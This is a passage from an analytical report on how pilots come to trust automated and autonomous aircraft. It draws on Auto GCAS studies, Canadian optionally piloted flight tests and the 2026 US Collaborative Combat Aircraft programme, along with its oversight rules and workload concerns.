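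The aircraft recorded the view through Ocho's head-up display, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* uses the video to illustrate a save. Pilots could watch the jet head for the ground with nobody flying it and then right itself. The video was also good evidence against the idea that only weak pilots need help, because Ocho had made no obvious mistake and had no warning that he was about to pass out.

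Pilots also gained more ordinary experience, because their training now included PARS, a related function that flies a recovery when the pilot asks for one. They could feel the manoeuvre without coming within seconds of the ground. But concern was growing about a new kind of nuisance activation.

By the third year the system was part of the pilots' curriculum, and nearly everyone knew about the saves. Instructors had begun using the chevrons to teach strafing, in which a pilot dives towards a ground target and fires the gun. This is fairly close to the use that worried some of the test pilots, although their worry was about pilots showing off, not training under instruction. Trust was already very high before the fix for the new nuisance problem arrived. Pilots understood the problem and could predict when it would occur. The pilots whom Lopez and colleagues interviewed had asked for much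 the same understanding and predictability after an ethical breach.

About two-thirds of the pilots in the third year had still never experienced Auto GCAS taking control of their aircraft. Their trust must have come largely from other people's experience, from training and from PARS. This is encouraging for air forces, because few pilots will have flown with a CCA in its first years, but it also means that a squadron's trust can depend heavily on which stories its pilots hear.

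The study cannot show how much each cause contributed, because the saves, the training and the pilots' own experience all increased together, and there was no comparison group that lacked one of them. Lyons does not report how many pilots took part in more than one year, so some of the change may reflect who answered. The researchers also gave their results to engineers, who used them to improve the system. Even if every pilot trusts the system, that trust may not match its reliability. Data on whether pilots had started flying lower, and how often they still switched the system off, would help show whether it does.

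The US Navy also plans to fit Auto GCAS to its Super Hornet and Growler carrier jets, Aviation Week reported in 2026. In December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system too, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

### Cues before, evidence after

Auto GCAS does not explain its actions during a pull-up. There would hardly be time, since a person can say only three or four words in 1.5 seconds. Pilots learned what they needed beforehand from training and the chevrons, and afterward from recordings and technical accounts of what had gone wrong.

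The chevrons are closest to level 3 of the scheme by Chen and colleagues, because they forecast what the system is about to do and when. They can leave out the reason because the system intervenes for only one, which a trained pilot already knows.

The evidence afterwards came mostly through people, as engineers traced errors and pilots passed on the stories and the video. Ocho's instructor, Maj. Luke O'Sullivan, had seen the system save his student and already thought it valuable when he met its developers that August, but he told Thuloweit that he hadn't really thought about all the code and testing behind it. This supports Wood's view that familiarity can do much of what people expect explanation to do. Still, the pilots' familiarity was quite specific. They knew when the system would act and what it would do, even if few could have described the software.

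The study shows that pilots could come to trust a machine that takes over their aircraft, even without a running commentary from it. No one compared these cues with such a commentary, so we can't conclude that commentary would have failed.

### An aircraft that flies itself

A second field record comes from Canada. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) looks back at about 200 hours of tests from 2021 to 2023 on a small two-seat aeroplane that could taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself. A safety pilot aboard could take over at any time, and some flights had a remote pilot instead. Two test pilots and three engineers reviewed cockpit videos and flight data from their own tests, then estimated their trust at each point from 0 (none) to 1 (absolute).

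They also estimated a threshold, the amount of trust they needed to leave the machine in control. A person takes over when the threshold rises above their trust. Suppose a pilot's trust stays at 0.7 throughout a flight. If the threshold is 0.4 in cruise and 0.8 on landing, the pilot will leave the machine in control in cruise and take over on landing. Changes in the threshold may be one reason general trust predicted so little about when the Army's simulator participants used automation.

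During take-off, the pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengages the autonomy. Even a safe, stable dip of the nose just after lift-off could make the pilot distrust it. Landing had the highest threshold for trust. In cruise, trust rose slowly as the machine held its course more precisely than the pilot could and gave a smoother ride. Taxiing carried little risk, but the pilot sometimes grew impatient with the machine's gentle acceleration and braking and took over, even though the engineers thought the system was working as intended.

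Knowing that the autonomy had finer control than they did was not always enough for pilots to trust it. In some tests, the aircraft had to rock back and forth so that engineers could measure its stability. Pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they were flying than when the autonomy was. Explaining its accuracy to them would probably have changed little, because they already knew about it.

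This evidence is thinner than the F-16 study because it comes from five people, and the company developing the aircraft employed several of the researchers. The participants rated their trust only afterwards, using clues such as hand positions and how often the pilot had disengaged the autonomy, so their trust curves cannot independently explain that behaviour. The idea of a changing threshold is still useful for CCAs, since it suggests asking flight leads about particular tasks and moments, not just about the aircraft. But a flight lead miles from a CCA cannot feel the aircraft move or keep a hand on the switch, as a safety pilot can.

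### One manoeuvre and no moral choice

Auto GCAS was unusually easy to learn. It has one manoeuvre, which pilots already knew, and a pilot who has seen it a few times has seen nearly all of the system's behaviour. A CCA has many possible actions, and two chevrons could not show a flight lead which one was coming.

Pilots also share the purpose of Auto GCAS, since none of them wants to hit the ground. In Wright-Patterson AFB's *711 HPW researches Human-Machine Trust*, Lyons contrasts the system with the cartoon paper clip that used to pop up on computer screens, which he says had "zero shared intent with its users". A CCA may create a conflict that Auto GCAS never does, because a flight lead under fire may want it to attack when its rules require it to hold back.

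A CCA's restraint also has no obvious equivalent of the nuisance budget. Engineers could ask pilots to fly simulated attacks and mark the point at which each would call off the strike because of civilians nearby. That would show when a CCA's refusals were likely to annoy pilots, but not when it ought to refuse, because pilots' comfort does not decide how much risk to civilians is acceptable. With Auto GCAS, physics determines the last safe moment, and pilots only had to say how much earlier they would tolerate help. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a 2025 evaluation of a NASA system for light aircraft, could therefore concentrate on protection and nuisance.

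It would also be harder to show afterwards that a CCA had acted correctly. Ocho's video persuaded people because anyone watching could see what would have happened without the pull-up. If a CCA correctly holds fire near a village, the recording may show only a truck driving away. A squadron that wanted its pilots to learn from such decisions would have to find them in the mission data and discuss them in the debrief, along with the cases in which the CCA held fire for no good reason.

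## Flight programmes and rules: bringing uncrewed wingmen into squadrons

F-16 pilots had flown with Auto GCAS for several years before nearly all of them trusted it. No ordinary squadron has a CCA yet, but the US Air Force has ordered two types into production. Fighter pilots first commanded real CCAs in flight in 2026. That year, the US government also issued several orders to speed up the adoption of military AI.

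### What flies in December 2026

The two types are General Atomics' FQ-42 Vengeance and Anduril's FQ-44 Fury. The Air Force wants them to start entering service around the end of the decade and plans to have at least 500 by 2032 (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*). The prototypes, designated YFQ-42 and YFQ-44, have fired weapons in tests and flown beside crewed fighters. F-22 pilots will be the first to command CCAs from the air. The Air Force has not made clear how many CCAs each pilot will lead, and past proposals have ranged from three to eight. The Air Force may take up to six designs forward in the programme's second round. Concept work for that round could end by May 2027 (Novelly, 2026, *Up to six designs could move ahead*).

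Pilots give uncrewed wingmen orders on a tablet. In October 2025 an F-22 pilot used one to direct an MQ-20 Avenger, an older drone standing in for a CCA, over a Nevada test range, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). BoltFlight's *U.S. Air Force Demonstrates F-22 and MQ-20 Avenger Manned-Unmanned Teaming* describes a drill with the same two aircraft types in which the pilot ordered the drone to fly to waypoints, patrol an area and engage an airborne threat. The drone's software turned each order into manoeuvres, so the pilot did not steer it.

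In October 2026, a real CCA replaced the stand-in. D'Urso reports that the F-22 pilot directed a single YFQ-44A through manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Pilots had flown crewed fighters beside CCAs that summer but had not controlled the CCAs. The October flight showed that a pilot can send orders from the cockpit to a CCA and that its software can carry them out. The flight involved only one CCA and no real enemy, so it demanded about as little of the pilot's attention as such a flight can.

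The next month, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported that CCAs had flown in formation for the first time and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that in early December two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew about 1,785 miles from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise. Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet* describes the evaluations there as the largest so far.

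Lt. Col. Lyndon Bartlett, director of operations at the Experimental Operations Unit, said in September that the CCAs would join older and newer fighters in an offensive mission at Emerald Flag. He expected small steps like this to build trust, and thought the lessons about trust would be as valuable as finding out whether the radio worked. The exercise has only just begun, so his expectation is untested.

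Australia's air force was the first customer for another such aircraft, Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which took part in the Pacific exercise Valiant Shield earlier in 2026. Trevithick and Altman note that the American experimental unit was involved, although the MQ-28 is not part of the US programme. The aircraft's participation is weak evidence of what the crews around it thought. Canada's tests of an optionally piloted aeroplane provide better evidence on aircrew outside the United States, because the pilots estimated their trust at each stage of flight.

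### Fixed procedures and changing software

Before a military aircraft can fly routinely, its service has to judge it airworthy, or safe to fly. On a February panel recorded in the Air & Space Forces Association's *AI Autonomy in the Fight* (2026), Col. Timothy Helfrich, who manages the purchase of CCAs, said their software has two parts. Flight autonomy covers basics such as taking off, following a route and not crashing. It falls under the airworthiness judgement, so it changes slowly. Mission autonomy chooses the tactics. Because flight autonomy limits what mission autonomy can make the aircraft do, the Air Force can update mission autonomy much more often. Helfrich wants to be able to do so overnight or between sorties.

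The software that a flight lead most needs to predict will therefore change most often, though the lead could still count on the aircraft not to fly into the ground.

Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen, the experimental unit's commander, sees fast updates as an advantage. In the Air & Space Forces Association's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026), a transcript of another February panel, he describes a "dream" in which pilots debrief something they disliked about a CCA's behaviour and fly with corrected software the next morning. He admits this may be some way off. Such updates would let squadrons correct a CCA almost as quickly as a lead and a human wingman can agree on a fix in a debrief, but someone would have to check overnight that the correction had not broken anything else.

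Procedures also matter to aircrew who never command a CCA. In a large strike, each group of aircraft keeps to an assigned block of airspace. Jensen gave the example of a package of 150 aircraft, in which everyone has to trust the autonomous ones to stay in their block and, in training, not to stray into someone else's on the way home. An explanation on a flight lead's tablet would not help the other crews, who need the CCA to always obey the same traffic rules as everyone else.

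How to qualify the software and the people who use it is less settled. Jensen says his unit treats the mission software much like a student pilot. It has to show that it can stay in its airspace and avoid other aircraft before it gets harder tasks. This resembles the parental attitude that Lopez and colleagues found among pilots. Jensen expects the people using it to need little formal instruction in the controls. When somebody asked whether the tablet needed a guidebook and a training syllabus, his unit replied that nobody has a manual for their smartphone. An intuitive tablet may make a CCA easy to direct, but pilots still need to learn when it is likely to make mistakes, such as taking a weather station for a missile radar.

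In an April 2026 trial, members of Jensen's unit, rather than engineers or test pilots, prepared and controlled a YFQ-44A for every sortie. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* quotes Jensen as saying that they were working at a speed and level of risk that the service's most senior leaders had accepted.

It may become harder to tell who commands the aircraft. Military Times (2026) describes the aim as letting pilots delegate tactical tasks while keeping command authority. But Jensen expects a CCA to have no single operator, and says dozens of people might interact with it in a day. One person could set its limits before take-off, another could lead it towards the target, and a third could take over just before it needed permission to fire. The third might know little about what the first two had told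 it to do.

Garamone (2023) reports in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that Defense Department policy requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon to take appropriate care and to follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. Rules of engagement are a commander's orders about when aircrew may use force. A handover in the air would therefore have to pass on the CCA's current limits as well as control of it, because the new flight lead could hardly take appropriate care without knowing them.

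### What the rules require people to understand

In 2020 the Defense Department adopted five ethical principles, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. This means people should exercise judgement and remain responsible, take steps to reduce unintended bias, test systems for well-defined uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Traceability, the principle closest to explanation, means that "relevant personnel" should appropriately understand the technology, how its developers built it and how it operates. Others should also be able to audit its methods, data sources and documentation.

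The words "relevant" and "appropriate" can be read in many ways. An engineer who can inspect the training data would meet the description, as would an accident investigator with access to the design records. But a flight lead who wants to know why a CCA turned east might get no answer from either of them.

A second document, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomy in weapons. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and updated it in January 2023, according to Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* also lists requirements for testing and for humans to be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways. In the 2023 version, the demands for understanding compare with the principle and with squadron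 custom like this:

| Rule or custom | What people should be able to understand | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability principle | The technology, its development and its methods of operation | "Relevant personnel" |
| Directive 3000.09, on interfaces | The system's status, and how to switch its functions on and off | Trained operators |
| Directive 3000.09, on training | What the autonomy does, and its capabilities and limits in realistic conditions | Operators and commanders |
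| Squadron debrief | Why a wingman made a particular decision | The flight lead and the rest of the flight |

Only the debrief, which is a custom, calls for the reason behind a particular act. A CCA could satisfy the interface rule by showing its status, roughly level 1 of the scheme by Chen and colleagues, without giving its reasons. The training rule is closer to what Wood wants for handlers, since it covers where a system fails, but it is hard to reconcile with the hope that pilots will need no manual.

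The directive does not require a human to approve every shot. The CCA programme is stricter, at least for now. Helfrich called it a "red line" that a human will decide whether to use lethal force. But a programme manager's promise is easier to change than a directive, and the directive itself is under revision.

A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue an update to the directive and ordered a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. That set a deadline of 3 September. One of the memorandum's aims, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026) wrote to the Defense Secretary to ask how the department would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited operators' ability to exercise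 judgement. In late July, Tan (2026) was still arguing about what the update should say in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, so the 2023 version was current until at least then. A revision could change any of the directive's requirements in the table.

The future of the 2020 principles is also uncertain. A January 2026 order required AI vendors to let the department put their models to "any lawful use". According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the order implies that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. Traceability might survive such a review more easily than the other principles, because commanders who want faster deployment still need to find out why an aircraft failed.

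CSIS proposes widening the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that combines sensor data and selects targets. The wider definition would matter for CCAs even if a pilot always gives the order to fire. In the drone experiment by Holbrook and colleagues, participants made every final decision but often reversed a correct identification because a robot disagreed. A rule that covers only the moment of firing would not address most of that influence.

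### Simulation and live flight

Former Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall argued in July 2026 that pilots should build trust in CCAs through simulations and exercises. "You have to accumulate a basis for trust over time," he said, as quoted in *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026). The current Air Force programme already takes this approach. Air Combat Command says the experimental unit will refine its ideas in simulators, then verify the results in live flights.

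Lt. Cmdr. Mark Jbeily, an F/A-18 pilot who teaches tactics at a Navy weapons school, puts more weight on live flight. In TWZ's 2025 article *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen*, he says that a pilot's wings are a sign of trust because they show that the wearer has been through a known training pipeline and will behave predictably. He wants a CCA to be just as predictable, and he wants pilots to be able to ask in a debrief why it did what it did. He accepts that simulation will have a role, since a pilot may never see a CCA that is hundreds of miles away, but thinks there has to be "some element of live flight". He compares this to the Navy's practice of having pilots fire real missiles on a test range to become comfortable with the weapon. This was one instructor's opinion, given before the Navy had chosen a CCA.

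A rough calculation shows why a squadron would want both. If a CCA makes no serious misjudgement in *n* independent flights, the 95% upper limit on its rate of such misjudgements is about

3 / *n*

Thirty clean live flights would be consistent with a misjudgement rate as high as 10%. Three thousand clean simulated flights would lower that limit to 0.1%, but only for the kinds of misjudgement that the simulation can reproduce. If the simulated enemy never uses a certain kind of decoy, no number of runs will show how the CCA responds to it.

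Helfrich says the software has so far behaved in the air as it did in simulation, although the team is still learning how to allow for wind. This is good evidence about how the software flies but weaker evidence about its judgement, because these early flights involved no real enemy and no civilians to protect. Helfrich then asked the panel's two officers in flight suits how they come to trust the aircraft, and Jensen answered that they see it do what they expect "over and over again".

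Officials on these panels mostly treated trust as a matter of predictability. They dealt with ethics separately, through the rule that a human decides on lethal force. That rule covers the gravest decision, but a CCA makes other choices that aircrew might judge morally, such as whether to protect itself by leaving a threatened fighter.

### More to explain and less time to listen

On 1 December 2026 Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, the senior military officer in the Air Force's acquisition office, warned that "massive cognitive load" was overwhelming operators. Trevithick reports that Cropsey spoke generally at first, then turned to CCAs. Once engineers have connected all the sensors, Cropsey said, "we risk drowning people in the data". He wants a complex battle to look simple to the pilot, much as a smartphone hides its electronics behind an easy screen.

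Officials had sounded more confident in 2025. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *'Kill More, Die Less'* quotes a speaker that year as saying that "we" had reduced pilots' workload enough for them to use the aircraft very effectively. In February 2026 Jensen called the burden of managing other aircraft "quite high", though he expected it to fall as the autonomy improved. The remarks may refer to different tasks, and none came with a measurement. Still, the later remarks are consistent with the views of fighter pilots who, years before any of them could fly with an autonomous wingman, named added workload as their biggest concern about one.

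The wish for explanations conflicts with the pilot's limited time to listen. Suppose each CCA must send a report every five minutes. If a pilot leads three CCAs, 20-second reports with reasons and forecasts would fill a fifth of the pilot's listening time. With eight, they would fill more than half. Two-second reports would fill only 2% with three CCAs and 5% with eight, but would leave out most of the reasoning.

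Helfrich says the pilots who helped develop the tablet at first wanted every piece of information and control over every detail. After seeing the software perform a task hundreds of times in simulation, they asked for less information and began to give the software broad instructions, like plays in American football. Experienced users then told newcomers that they could ask for the extra information but wouldn't need it.

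This evidence is useful because the operators were reacting to a real interface and the developers watched their preferences change. But it doesn't show why pilots came to want less information. They may have learned when the software was reliable, or they may have stopped checking. Helfrich gave no figures on how many errors they caught before and after. The developers could test this by inserting occasional bad decisions into the simulation and comparing how often experienced pilots noticed them with the short display and with the full one.

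Much of the explaining has moved to the debrief. The programme's simulator records the software's commands and the inputs that led to them, and pilots review these in virtual debriefs. Helfrich admits that the record "doesn't know everything". An explanation of a strange turn can wait for the debrief, but an explanation of a strike can't, because the pilot has to judge the target before the weapon leaves the aircraft.

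Cropsey's ideal display would turn data from many sensors into an intuitive choice about "what to shoot". The simpler that choice looks, the less the pilot may see of the evidence behind it, yet the directive requires the pilot to take appropriate care. A display could reasonably give reasons only when someone might die, and not for routine changes of course. Even then, the pilot might have several explanations to review at once, because eight CCAs could find several targets at the same time.

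In February Cropsey had said that people cannot trust something they cannot describe. He suggested introducing AI in narrow tasks, so that users can still tell whether an output makes sense given the input. This approach is compatible with a simple display if pilots have already learned how the software behaves, one task at a time. Frequent updates would make that learning harder.

### What aircrew have changed, and what they have not

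Officials' frequent statements that trust is essential do not show that aircrew's views affect decisions, but a few decisions can be linked to those views. The developers simplified the tablet after pilots said what they no longer wanted to see. Lincoln Laboratory built its debrief tool after Jensen's unit objected to having engineers search through code. Helfrich says the contracts pay software companies to act on operators' feedback. The tablet and contract examples come from officials describing their own programme on a conference stage, so they may well be the flattering ones.

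The clearest example of automation being removed for lack of explanation comes from the US Space Force and did not involve aircrew. Shannon Pallone, who buys command-and-control systems for the service, said on the February panel that her team had to remove the automation from one system because battle managers, who had to justify its recommendations to their bosses, could not understand how it reached its answers. Once users had learned which factors went into a decision, she said, the automation could go back in. A flight lead would face similar questions after a strike, but a pilot has less time to study a recommendation than a battle manager at a desk.

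All of this affected how a system works or when people use it, but the decision to buy CCAs at all came from above. A sceptical squadron could not have stopped it, or the Defense Department's wider push for AI and autonomy. The Air Force ordered both types into production before either had flown in a large exercise, and while a general in its acquisition office still considered the workload problem unsolved. In January 2026 the Defense Department issued three memoranda that, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), set a "wartime-speed" agenda for AI. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that the department was setting deadlines for a new command in December, two months after the Defense Secretary proposed it.

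Technical and regulatory problems also limit how squadrons can use CCAs, however much pilots trust them. The TWZ article on Jbeily cites a Marine Corps officer who said in 2025 that keeping such drones from colliding with crewed aircraft was still a challenge. The Air Force also needs clearances to fly CCAs across the country, and the current versions cannot refuel in the air.

Aircrew will have more say over how CCAs are used once the aircraft arrive. Some F-16 units flew with Auto GCAS switched off after the Air Force had paid for it and installed it, and a flight lead could similarly keep a CCA at the back or assign it only jamming. Ordering 500 aircraft does not determine how flight leads will use them. The experimental unit could start to measure this at Emerald Flag by counting how often flight leads send their CCAs ahead, hold them back or send them home, and by asking why in the debrief.
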